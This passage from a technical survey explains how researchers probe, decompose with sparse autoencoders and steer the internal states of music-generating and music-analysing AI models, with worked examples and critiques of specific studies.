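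Within a sequence, the divergence was 0.002, below the random baseline of 0.004. Across sequences, it was 0.006, far above the random baseline of 0.00003 but still tiny. Le draws no firm conclusion, and notes that the local key may be too abstract for such a model or that head relevance may be the wrong measure.

One stronger reason for caution is that the model barely learned its own task. It reconstructed 62% of the entries that record which pitches are sounding, compared with 61% for an untrained model. It reconstructed 80% of the entries for the bass note, compared with 56% for the untrained model. But only two of the 19 bass-note entries are switched on, one for the pitch and one for the letter name, so marking every entry as off would get 89% right. We cannot tell from a model this weak whether good pre-training teaches harmony.

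The two experiments also measure relevance differently. The pre-trained model has no output for a key such as G major, so Le traces relevance back from the sum of all its outputs, whatever the key. If part of the original effect came from starting at a different output for each key, that part would vanish here even if the heads did distinguish keys.

### The missing causal test

All of these results come from observing heads as they run, and Le never switches one off. To test whether the model depends on the heads with the highest relevance for G major, one could set their outputs to zero or to an average and count how often the model still recognises G major. The comparisons should be removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and removing heads that are highly relevant in every key, since removing the latter might damage all predictions equally. If the relevance scores are faithful,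 removing the G major heads should harm G major predictions more than predictions of other keys. A stricter test would replace those heads' outputs with outputs recorded during a passage in another key and check whether the prediction changes to that key.

This test would take little compute. A single run labels all 512 slices, so switching off each of the 144 heads in turn takes 144 extra runs per sequence, or 14,400 for the 100 sequences Le sampled. Removing heads one at a time might miss some that matter, because a model with this much spare capacity for finding the key could lose any one head and still give the same answer. Removing them in groups, starting with the most relevant, would show how many of the 144 the prediction depends on.

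## Reading musical knowledge from internal states with linear probes

Researchers use probing to find out what information a model's internal states contain. This is a simpler question than whether the model needs a particular head, which they test by switching the head off. To probe a model, a researcher runs it on labelled music without changing its weights, records the internal state for each example, and trains a linear probe to predict the label from that state. The same method can recover board positions from models that play games.

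### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c for each possible answer c. Given a state h, it picks the answer with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c)

With only two answers, one list of weights is enough, and the sign of the score decides. Suppose a model represents each chord with two numbers, and the probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0:

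| Chord | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C major | (3, 1) | 2 |
| A minor | (1, 3) | −2 |
| G major | (5, 4) | 1 |
| E minor | (4, 5) | −1 |
| F major | (2, 0) | 2 |
| D minor | (0, 2) | −2 |

The difference between the two numbers, measured along the direction (1, −1), separates major from minor. Neither number does so alone, because the first is higher for E minor than for C major, and the second is higher for G major than for A minor.

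To find this direction, training first converts each score s into a probability of "major", 1 / (1 + e^−s), which is 0.88 for C major and 0.73 for G major. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. This penalty is 0.13 for C major and 0.31 for G major, so correctly classified chords influence the weights more when they are nearer the boundary. The researcher then measures accuracy on new chords. If B flat major has the state (4, 2) and B minor has (3, 2), the probe classifies both as major and gets one of the two right.

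Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could compute the label from states that encode only the notes. Some of the studies below still use a probe with a hidden layer, and this makes a large difference for chords.

### What to compare the accuracy with

It helps to compare a probe with a classifier that always gives the same answer, and with the same probe trained on the raw input, such as the notes or the sound spectrum. These comparisons would also have helped with Keller and colleagues' attention classifiers.

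An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, is a stricter comparison. Its attention layers already mix information from different moments, and a probe with thousands of inputs can often extract a label from a random mixture. Only the margin over this copy is due to what the model learned. Finally, the researcher can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still beats chance on new examples, something is wrong with the test.

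### Jukebox and the key of dance tracks

Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021), in *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, probed Jukebox, a transformer trained on about a million songs to generate recorded music. Each of its 72 layers produces 4,800 numbers about 345 times a second, which comes to more than 10 gigabytes across all layers for a 24-second clip. They kept only the middle layer's numbers and averaged them over time. For each task they tried 216 probe settings, some linear and some with a hidden layer of 512 units, and chose the best on separate validation data.

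Across four tasks (tagging, genre, key and emotion), Jukebox's states scored 69.9 on average, compared with 53.7 for the best model trained on human-written tags. On the key task, which used electronic dance music and gave partial credit for near misses such as naming the relative key, Jukebox scored 66.7. Always answering "F minor" scored 15.0, and three other pre-trained models did no better. One of them was trained on transposed examples, and Castellon and colleagues suspect this removed the information about key.

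The most informative comparison is with chroma, a hand-designed summary of how strongly each of the twelve note names sounds, regardless of octave. Chroma scored 56.5, which is enough to match most of Jukebox's lead over "F minor". The remaining ten points suggest that Jukebox represents something more, although the chroma probe received only 72 numbers as input and the study did not test an untrained copy of Jukebox.

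### Testing one concept at a time

Because musical concepts are correlated in real songs, a probe for key might be relying on tempo or instrument instead. *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced SynTheory, seven synthetic datasets that each vary one concept and hold the rest as constant as possible. The chord dataset, for example, has 13,248 clips, one for every combination of 12 roots, 4 qualities (major, minor, augmented and diminished), 3 inversions and 92 instruments, and the probe classifies each clip by chord quality.

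The study compared Jukebox and three sizes of MusicGen, which generates music from text descriptions, with hand-designed audio features. The scores are accuracies, except for tempo, which is scored by R², the share of the variation in tempo that the probe predicts.

| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen small | MusicGen large | Combined hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.866 | 0.941 |
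| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.972 |
| Chord quality | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.936 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the models encode music theory, but note that the hand-designed features do about as well as MusicGen. For notes, intervals, scales and chords, the table gives little evidence that the models add anything that isn't already easy to extract from the audio.

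The results for chord progressions are more convincing. Six of the ten major-key progressions in SynTheory use the same four chords (I, IV, V and vi) in different orders, so they have the same average pitch content and differ only in order. The hand-designed features capture order only through changes between neighbouring moments. Jukebox beats these features by ten points, and MusicGen large beats them by three. But attention mixes earlier moments into later ones even with random weights, so a comparison with an untrained copy of each model would be especially useful here.

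The chord scores could also reflect memorisation. The dataset has only 144 combinations of root, quality and inversion, each played on 92 instruments. With a random split that puts 70% of clips in the training set, each combination appears there on about 64 instruments, so the probe could memorise 144 sounds without learning what minor chords have in common. Keeping a few roots out of the training set entirely would prevent this. Wei and colleagues did something similar for tempo, testing only on speeds slower or faster than any in training.

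### One attention head at a time

*Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) examines where MusicGen represents musical information. The large version of the model has 1,536 attention heads, 32 in each of its 48 layers. The researchers trained a separate linear probe on each head's 64-number output at the last time step of a clip.

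The data for instrument detection came from recordings with separate tracks, with each passage mixed twice, once with the instrument and once without. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the probe can't rely on the song or the genre. Using the best attention head for each instrument gave an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 95.1% for a network trained for the task. Drums and bass were easier to detect than guitar and piano. Drums also change the sound spectrum drastically, so a probe trained on the spectrum itself would have shown how much of this result depended on MusicGen.

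Only a few heads did well on key. The best one scored 58.5 on the dance music that Castellon and colleagues used, and a version of MusicGen trained to follow a given melody reached 62.1. Chroma scored 56.5 on the same music with 72 numbers, so the best of 1,536 heads holds roughly as much readable information about key as a pitch count. Koo and colleagues suggest users could control the music by adjusting the relevant heads, but did not try it. A head from which key is easy to read may also be passing on information that other heads computed.

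### Why chord quality is hard for a linear probe

MusicGen's near-perfect chord scores on SynTheory seem to contradict *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs* (Ma and Xia, 2024). Ma and Xia played single chords to MusicGen and found that it had trouble forming linearly separable representations of chord quality. The results probably differ because of the probes. Wei and colleagues probed the transformer states with a hidden layer of 512 units, which can pick up chord information that isn't linearly separable.

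Take a state that merely lists which of the twelve pitch classes are sounding, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A linear probe gives each pitch class a weight and adds up the weights of a chord's three notes. Now add the scores of all twelve major chords. Every pitch class occurs in exactly three of them, once as root, once as third and once as fifth, so the total is

3 × (sum of the twelve weights) + 12b

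The twelve minor chords give the same total for the same reason, so the scores can't be positive for every major chord and negative for every minor one. Chord quality depends on the distance between notes. A hidden layer can compute that distance from a list of notes, but a linear probe can't.

A linear probe can, however, identify the root of a major or minor chord from a plain list of which notes are sounding, because the root is the only note whose fifth above is also sounding. The probe can add the entries for each candidate root and its fifth, which gives 2 for the true root and at most 1 for any other note. A companion study, *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?* (Ma, Li and Xia, 2024), reports that MusicGen and MERT, a model for analysing recordings, represent the chord root more strongly than the chord quality, especially in deeper layers. The study interprets this as a preference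 of the models, but a linear probe would show the same preference on a plain list of notes.

Ma and Xia also intervened by adding directions for other musical concepts to the residual stream. When they probed for chord quality again, the results improved substantially. Changing a single head in every layer was enough for a significant gain. Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026) write in *What Makes a Good Layer?* that the added directions were for the root and the third, and that the gain suggests chord quality is present but not readily accessible. But the root and third together determine whether a chord is major or minor. If the added directions matched each chord's own notes, the researchers were supplying both parts of the answer, and later layers only had to combine them. Adding the directions for a wrong third would test this. If the probe's output then matched the quality implied by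 the added notes, it would reflect the intervention and not MusicGen's own knowledge.

### What later studies changed

Some later work uses better comparisons. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) studied ACE-Step 1.5, which turns lyrics into songs. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, disguised any mention of the artist's own name, and trained a probe to identify the artist from the model's lyric encoder. The probe was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing, 8.5% for a probe on word counts and 15.3% for one on the encoder's input. None of a thousand runs with shuffled labels came close to that accuracy. The probe also worked among artists of the same genre, so it was not just detecting genre.

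Information about the artist seems to remain in the finished song. A probe on a separate audio model's description of the generated recordings identified the artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Vohra and colleagues argue that the artist must therefore be detectable in the sound. But the lyrics are sung in the generated songs, so the audio model may be responding more to the words than to musical style.

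On real music, a model's internal states can also be less useful than a simple representation of the audio. *Chord Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) used MusicGen's internal states as input to a chord recogniser and got 58.7% accuracy, which was worse than using an ordinary spectrogram with pitch-spaced frequency bands.

Kanatas and colleagues probed every layer of 12 models on up to 15 tasks. In models trained to fill in hidden audio, harmony was easiest to read about 30% of the way up the layers and rhythm about 64%. In models that predict the next token, harmony was easiest to read near the top. A study that probes only the middle layer, as Castellon and colleagues did, can therefore make one type of model seem to encode more musical knowledge than another. Kanatas and colleagues caution that these rankings hold only for the probe they used.

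Psychologists picture pitch as a rising helix that makes one turn per octave. To test whether music models arrange pitch this way, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, fitted a helix to the states of Jukebox and MusicGen for 36 notes on each of SynTheory's 92 instruments. They scored the fit by the inverse of the mean squared error. In Jukebox, scores ranged from 0.81 for the ocarina to 9.41 for the Hammond organ, all above the 0.37 for random points. Random points are an easy baseline, since any smooth path from low to high notes would probably beat them. The tests with artificial tones are more informative. A pure tone scored only 0.62, while a tone with added components one octave below and one, two and three octaves above scored 7.74. In such sounds, notes an octave apart share many components, so part of the helix may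 already be in the audio.

*From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to earlier results on key. Lin and Xia probed short moments of a recording instead of averages over a whole clip. In two models of recorded music, the clearest signal was whether the current chord was built on the fourth degree of the key (or of the relative major, for minor keys). Signals for the tonic and dominant were weaker, and an unsupervised search for features found neither. They then wrote a rule that works out the key from the chords identified by a probe at each moment. With one of the models, the rule scored 69.7 on the same dance music, with partial credit for near misses, slightly above the 66.7 of the key probe on Jukebox. The models differ, but the result shows that a good key score doesn't require a model to represent keys, because a probe can work out the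 key from chords by itself.

### Readable but unused

A model that represents chords may leave enough traces to identify the key and still choose its next note without ever using the key.

Control tasks address a related but different worry, which is that the probe did the work. Barez and colleagues credit the idea to a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains an identical probe on them, and subtracts:

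selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

One could give each of SynTheory's 144 chord combinations a random label from one to four, the same for every instrument. If the two-layer probe learned these labels with 95% accuracy, its selectivity on chord quality in MusicGen large, where it scores 98.9%, would be only 3.9 points.

The control should test for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position in the text, so position alone can't help the probe. Music probes need the same kind of control because cadences often fall every four or eight bars, and a cadence probe might succeed by reading the bar number. Even high selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information.

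To find out, the researcher has to change the state. One option is to remove the probe's direction. If ŵ is that direction scaled to length one, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

In the six-chord example, C major and A minor both move to (2, 2), G major and E minor to (4.5, 4.5), and F major and D minor to (1, 1). These two numbers no longer distinguish major from minor. But a real state has hundreds of numbers, and if a third one were 1 for major chords and 0 for minor chords, the removal would leave it in place and later layers could use it.

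*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this happens in small models that track things like the nesting of brackets. After removing the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states, and it regained the original accuracy in every case. So a model that still works after the removal may be using another copy of the information, while one that fails may simply depend on the particular copy that was removed. Jiang's remedy is to keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Two pre-trained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, but under 3% when random directions were removed. The information was also easiest to read several layers above the layer where removing a direction did the most damage.

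The same procedure would suit a music model. One could erase all linearly decodable information about the local key and check whether the next notes the model predicts still fit that key. If they did, either the model would not need the key to predict them, or it would store the key in a way that linear probes miss.

Researchers can also add the probe's direction to the model's internal states and check whether the music changes to match, as *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* does with key and mode probes on Bach chorales. Success shows that the direction can influence the output, but an added vector can act through a pathway that is otherwise inactive. Jiang credits earlier work by Makelov and colleagues with identifying this problem.

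All of these tests start from a label that someone chose. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) points out that probing can therefore miss any structure that researchers don't already know to look for.

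## Finding concepts without labels with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's internal states, without labels. It learns to rebuild each state from a few features chosen from a large set. Researchers then listen to the musical passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what they have in common. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to probe for.

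### Separating concepts that share neurons

Many neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts, as superposition would predict, so *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued against studying neurons one by one, even though that would be easier.

Suppose a model has only two numbers for representing three concepts, and gives each concept a direction of length one:

- drum roll: (0.8, 0.6)
- harpsichord: (−0.8, 0.6)
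- rain: (0, −1)

A drum roll of strength 10 produces the state (8, 6), and a harpsichord of strength 10 produces (−8, 6). The second number is 6 in both cases, so on its own it looks like a neuron for drums and harpsichords. The two numbers together still distinguish the concepts, as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions from a large number of such states. For a state x, it computes

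h = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

z = TopK(h)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which gives every feature a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The top-k step keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. These directions are the columns of W_d. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction:

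loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Some versions replace the top-k step with a penalty added to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the scores. This penalty also pushes most scores to zero, but it makes the remaining ones too small. Lin and Xia avoid this problem by using top-k.

Suppose training has found the three directions exactly, the encoder uses the same directions, and b_e and b_d are zero. For the drum roll at (8, 6), the encoder gives 10, −2.8 and −6. The two negative values become zero, and the decoder reconstructs (8, 6) exactly from the 10.

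Adding a harpsichord of strength 5 to the drum roll makes the state (4, 9). The scores are 8.6 for drum roll, 2.2 for harpsichord and −9 for rain.

- With k = 1, only the drum roll remains. The reconstruction is (6.88, 5.16) and the loss is 23.0, or 24% of the state's squared length.
- With k = 2, the reconstruction is (5.12, 6.48) and the loss falls to 7.6, or 8%. Both concepts are now present, but their strengths are wrong (8.6 and 2.2 instead of 10 and 5) because their directions aren't perpendicular.

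Music usually has several things going on at once, so a low k can easily remove something that matters.

### Forty autoencoders for MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes applied the method to MusicGen in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*. They ran about 160,000 clips from MusicSet, which combines three existing collections, through the small and large versions of the model without any text prompt. Most of the clips were around ten seconds long. They recorded the residual stream at layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 of the small model and layers 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46 of the large one.

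For each layer, Singh and colleagues trained four autoencoders, with k set to 32 or 100 and either 4 or 32 times as many features as the state has numbers. A state in the large model has 2,048 numbers, so its largest autoencoders have 65,536 features. Most features activated rarely. The researchers discarded features that never activated on the validation clips, as well as those that activated in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of clips.

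This left 4,697 features, of which 4,527 came from the large model. One autoencoder, at layer 2 of the large model, produced 2,344, about half the total. The number of distinct concepts must be lower, because different autoencoders sometimes found the same one.

The researchers found some features that match familiar categories, such as taiko and other low drums, hardstyle techno, Baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others are consistent but have no standard name. One activates on assorted electronic beeps, another on a single sustained note from any instrument, and a third on bell-like sounds that waver. A fourth activates on MIDI piano in pop ballads, apparently because of its rigid timing and even loudness. The project's website, hosted by MIT, adds examples such as a drum roll, music with rain, and a pedal tone (a held or repeated note) on B flat.

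None of the eight features that the study illustrates is a chord, a key or a cadence. The filter may be partly responsible. It counts a feature as active in a clip if the feature activates at any moment, and the C major chord is common in at least three major keys and their relative minors. A good detector for that chord could therefore activate in more than a quarter of the clips, and the filter would discard it. The researchers also summarised each feature by its average activation over a whole clip, which favours sounds that last, such as a harpsichord, over events that happen once, such as a cadence.

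### Labels written by other models

One step of MusicGen covers about 20 milliseconds of sound, which is too short for anyone to recognise much, so labelling a feature requires listening to longer clips. Singh and colleagues estimated that playing ten clips for each of 655 features from one autoencoder would take 18 hours, so they automated the labelling.

For each feature, they joined the ten clips that activated it most into one recording and gave it to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, which returned a name, a description and a confidence score. Separately, audio classifiers from the Essentia toolkit suggested tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. A third model, CLAP, then scored how well the labels matched the sound of the clips.

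In the large model, labels for features from later layers matched their clips better. But CLAP is an imperfect measure of this match, as the researchers acknowledge. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher overall than those from three newer Gemini models. The older model may be better at this task, or its style of label may simply get higher CLAP scores.

The researchers also asked 80 people to check labels for ten features each. Participants heard three clips, chose the best of the labels offered and rated their confidence out of five. Average confidence was 3.96 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. This is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because a participant could confidently choose "electronic" for three clips when the feature responds to something much narrower. No one heard clips that don't activate the feature. A better test would give listeners a label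 and a mixture of new clips, including some near misses, and ask which ones activate the feature.

The higher confidence in Essentia is also awkward for a method meant to discover new concepts, because Essentia's tags come from existing lists and cannot describe a pattern that has no name yet.

### Turning a feature up

A feature's decoder direction can also be used for steering. Singh and colleagues added it to the residual stream while MusicGen generated music from the prompt "Simple melody":

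x′ = x + αβw

Here w is the feature's direction, β is its highest activation on its top clips, and α is the steering strength, which they set to 1. They steered with each of 1,071 features from layers 24, 36 and 46 of the large model, and used CLAP to test whether the steered music was more similar to the feature's top clips than the unsteered music was.

The similarity rose for 268 features, or 25%, and this share ranged from 15% to 35% across the six autoencoders. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that a considerable share of the features can control the output. But an unrelated change to the music might raise the similarity about half the time, and for most features the intervention seems to have lowered it. Steering at full strength may have damaged the sound. The researchers did not report the same figure for random directions, which would have helped to settle this.

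Their listening test did include random directions. Ten people each judged ten sets of clips. Each set had an example of the target concept and three candidates: unsteered music, music steered with the feature, and music steered with equal strength in a random direction. Listeners matched the feature-steered version to the example 66 times out of 100, and chose each of the others 17 times. The test used only the 50 features that had steered best, so it shows that some features can steer the music, but not what fraction can. It also didn't include directions found by simpler methods, such as comparing two groups of clips.

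### Pitch, loudness and timbre in compressed audio

Many music generators produce latents, which are shorter sequences of vectors that a separate network creates by compressing audio. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the latents of three such networks, using about 31 hours of chorales, singing, drums, guitar and piano. Their features therefore describe the latents a generator works with, not the generator's internal states.

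To interpret the features, they trained linear probes on them. The probes identified pitch from 66 options with 75% to 87% accuracy. Loudness and timbre (simplified to the brightness of the sound) had 20 options each. Accuracy for loudness was 56% to 63% with EnCodec, one of the three systems, and 17% to 49% with the other two. Accuracy for timbre was 17% to 46%.

The study has no probe on the original latents, so these results don't show that the autoencoders made anything easier to read. The pitch labels are also doubtful for much of the music. They came from CREPE, a program for tracking a single melody, but more than a third of the audio was four-part chorales and another quarter was drums.

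Paek and colleagues then used the probes to track how songs develop in DiffRhythm, a generator that starts from noise and refines the whole song in 32 steps. Over 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. They describe loudness as still unresolved at the end, but their measure compares each step with the final one, so this can only mean that loudness was still changing just before the generator stopped.

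### Features in rings of twelve

Singh and colleagues interpreted each feature separately, but musical concepts often form related groups. Moving a C major chord up a semitone gives C sharp major, and twelve such moves return it to C major. Lin and Xia used this pattern to organise features from MuQ and MusicFM, two models that analyse recorded sound. They trained on 326 instrumental songs synthesised from MIDI files.

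Their method trains several autoencoders together, each on the same recordings at a different pitch. The autoencoders must all use the same feature numbers at the same moment, which encourages equivalent features to get the same number. With two autoencoders, A for the original and B for the version a semitone higher, it works like this:

1. Feature 7 in A responds to C major. At the same moment B receives C sharp major, so feature 7 in B comes to represent that chord.
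2. The researchers search A for the feature whose direction is most similar to feature 7 in B. If this is feature 31, then feature 31 in A should represent C sharp major.
3. They repeat the search from feature 31 to find D major, and so on. If the path returns to feature 7 after twelve steps, the features form a ring.

Someone who identifies one feature in the ring can name the other eleven. Lin and Xia used three autoencoders at a time to check each step from both sides.

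Both models have a ring of features for major chords and another for minor chords. This fits the earlier point that a linear probe can't separate all major chords from all minor ones if the state only lists the notes. The probe can still detect one particular chord, because giving C, E and G a weight of 1 each produces a total of 3 for C major and at most 2 for any other major or minor chord. The rings likewise represent "major" with twelve features instead of a single direction.

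MuQ also had a ring for the subdominant, the fourth-degree chord that gave the clearest signal in Lin and Xia's probes. In C major, one of the ring's features activates only on F major chords. Like the probes, the ring does not distinguish between relative keys, so it identifies the key signature but not whether the music is in the major or the minor key. Lin and Xia also played major and minor scales to MuQ and found no evidence that it recognised the key, which a trained listener could easily do.

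The table compares the rings in MuQ with features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with a linear probe trained on labels. The chord tests gave every method the correct chord boundaries. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Test music | Rings | Ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major and minor chords | Chinese pop | 79.0 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Major and minor chords | Japanese pop | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
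| Major and minor chords | Synthesised songs | 82.1 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Key signature | Mixed genres (FMAKv2) | 56.9 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Key signature | Nine genres (GTZAN) | 51.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Key signature | Electronic dance music | 50.5 | 47.2 | 47.7 |

The rings do nearly as well as the probe on chords and slightly better on key signatures, with far fewer labels. They still depend partly on labels, because Lin and Xia used a trained chord probe to decide which saved version of each autoencoder to keep. Lin and Xia also point out that the number twelve may partly reflect their choice to shift the recordings by a twelfth of an octave.

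### Separating a piece from its performance

*Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* (2026) describes an autoencoder that takes MusicGen's residual stream as input and has two branches, one for what identifies the work and one for what varies between performances. Contrastive training pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. Here, the matching relies on basic information about which work a recording contains. The researchers used recordings of classical works, jazz standards and pop covers.

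The autoencoder received no performer labels, but the performance branch still developed a structure related to the performer's identity. Steering along its directions could change who seemed to be playing while keeping the work the same. This structure may reflect the instrument, room and recording style rather than the performer's interpretation, because a performer's recordings tend to share all three. Recordings of several pianists on the same piano in the same studio would separate interpretation from these other factors.

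### Sound but not scores

All these autoencoders work with recorded sound, as does *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, a study of singing techniques. No published sparse autoencoder seems to have been trained on the internal states of a model that takes scores as input. The 2017 survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* predicted that sparse autoencoders would learn useful features from symbolic music, but this prediction was about autoencoders trained directly on the notes.

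Musical scores would make features much easier to check. Each time a feature activates, a program could list the pitch, the position in the bar and the surrounding notes, so researchers wouldn't have to ask Gemini what ten clips have in common. This is similar to how researchers compare the features of a game-playing model with the exact board position. The tokens would probably cause difficulty, because many features in a REMI model might only mark whether a pitch, a velocity or a duration comes next.

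### Missing information and changing features

An autoencoder's reconstruction always omits part of the model's state, and the squared error doesn't measure how important that part is. A direction that accounts for 1% of the state could still determine the next note. A more useful test is to replace the state with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Singh and colleagues report how many features each autoencoder produced, but not how much its reconstructions worsen MusicGen's predictions.

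They also lack a comparison with an untrained copy of the model. Taiko drums and harpsichords sound so different that even layers with random weights would probably separate them, and an autoencoder might then find a feature for each. The chord rings are less likely to arise this way, but Lin and Xia did not test an untrained model either.

A second autoencoder might also find different features from the first. Singh and colleagues looked for pairs of features that shared many of their top ten clips. Three autoencoders at layer 36 of the large model each found a feature for distorted rock, and two at layer 2 each found one for string orchestra, but most pairs had few or no clips in common. Lin and Xia repeated their training from different random starting points, which changed the feature numbers and many of the links between features. All three rings remained recognisable when each feature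 could have up to ten links, but the result differed from run to run when each could have only one.

Work on text suggests that common features are more stable than many researchers assumed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), compared autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two large text embedding models. Larger autoencoders kept many of the features that smaller ones found, and autoencoders trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. If this holds for music, features for rare styles should vary the most, and a concept that appears in only one run deserves little confidence.

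### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including the image-model neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

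Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

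*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a language model activates for two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

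Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons represent several unrelated concepts.

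Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have clearer neurons but still be harder to understand, because more of them act at once.

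For music, it matters which part of the model researchers study. Cammarata's argument concerns the neurons inside the MLPs, while Singh and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs more compression. If so, both approaches could be right, and an autoencoder would still be useful for the states that Singh and colleagues studied.

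Nobody seems to have tried the neuron approach on a music model. Researchers could find the clips that most activate each of MusicGen's neurons, label the neurons the same way as the autoencoder's features, and ask listeners to predict from the labels which new clips activate each neuron. If neurons did as well as features, researchers could skip training the autoencoders, though they would still have to name what the clips have in common.

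## Steering the music by adding a direction to the internal state

Steering changes a model's internal state while it generates music and leaves its weights alone. At each step, the researcher adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way, so a vector for high notes can also produce low ones.

### Where the vector comes from

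The simplest way to get a vector is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on passages that have an attribute and on passages that lack it, and subtracts the average states:

v = (average state with the attribute) − (average state without it)

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first rises with both pitch and loudness, and the second rises with loudness only.

| Passage | State |
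|---|---|
| High and quiet | (5, 1) |
| High and loud | (7, 3) |
| Low and quiet | (1, 1) |
| Low and loud | (3, 3) |

The high passages average (6, 2) and the low ones (2, 2), so v is (4, 0). Adding v with α = 1 moves the low, loud passage from (3, 3) to (7, 3), which is the state of the high, loud one. With α = 0.5, the passage moves halfway, to (5, 3).

Another option is to use a probe's weights as the vector. On these four passages, a probe for pitch would learn roughly the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels out loudness. The high passages then both score 4 and the low ones both score 0. This works well for reading pitch, but steering with the same direction also changes loudness. Adding twice this direction to the low, loud passage gives (5, 1), which is high but quiet. This happens because a probe's weights include components that help cancel out other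 properties, and steering adds those components to the state too.

A difference of means also captures any other average difference between the two groups of passages. If the high passages in the sample had been louder, say (7, 3) and (9, 5), the vector would have been (6, 2), and steering towards high notes would also have made the music louder.

The vector can also be the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder's feature, as in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*. Training the autoencoder requires no labelled passages, but someone has to find a feature that matches the desired attribute, and there may not be one.

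### Pitch and note length

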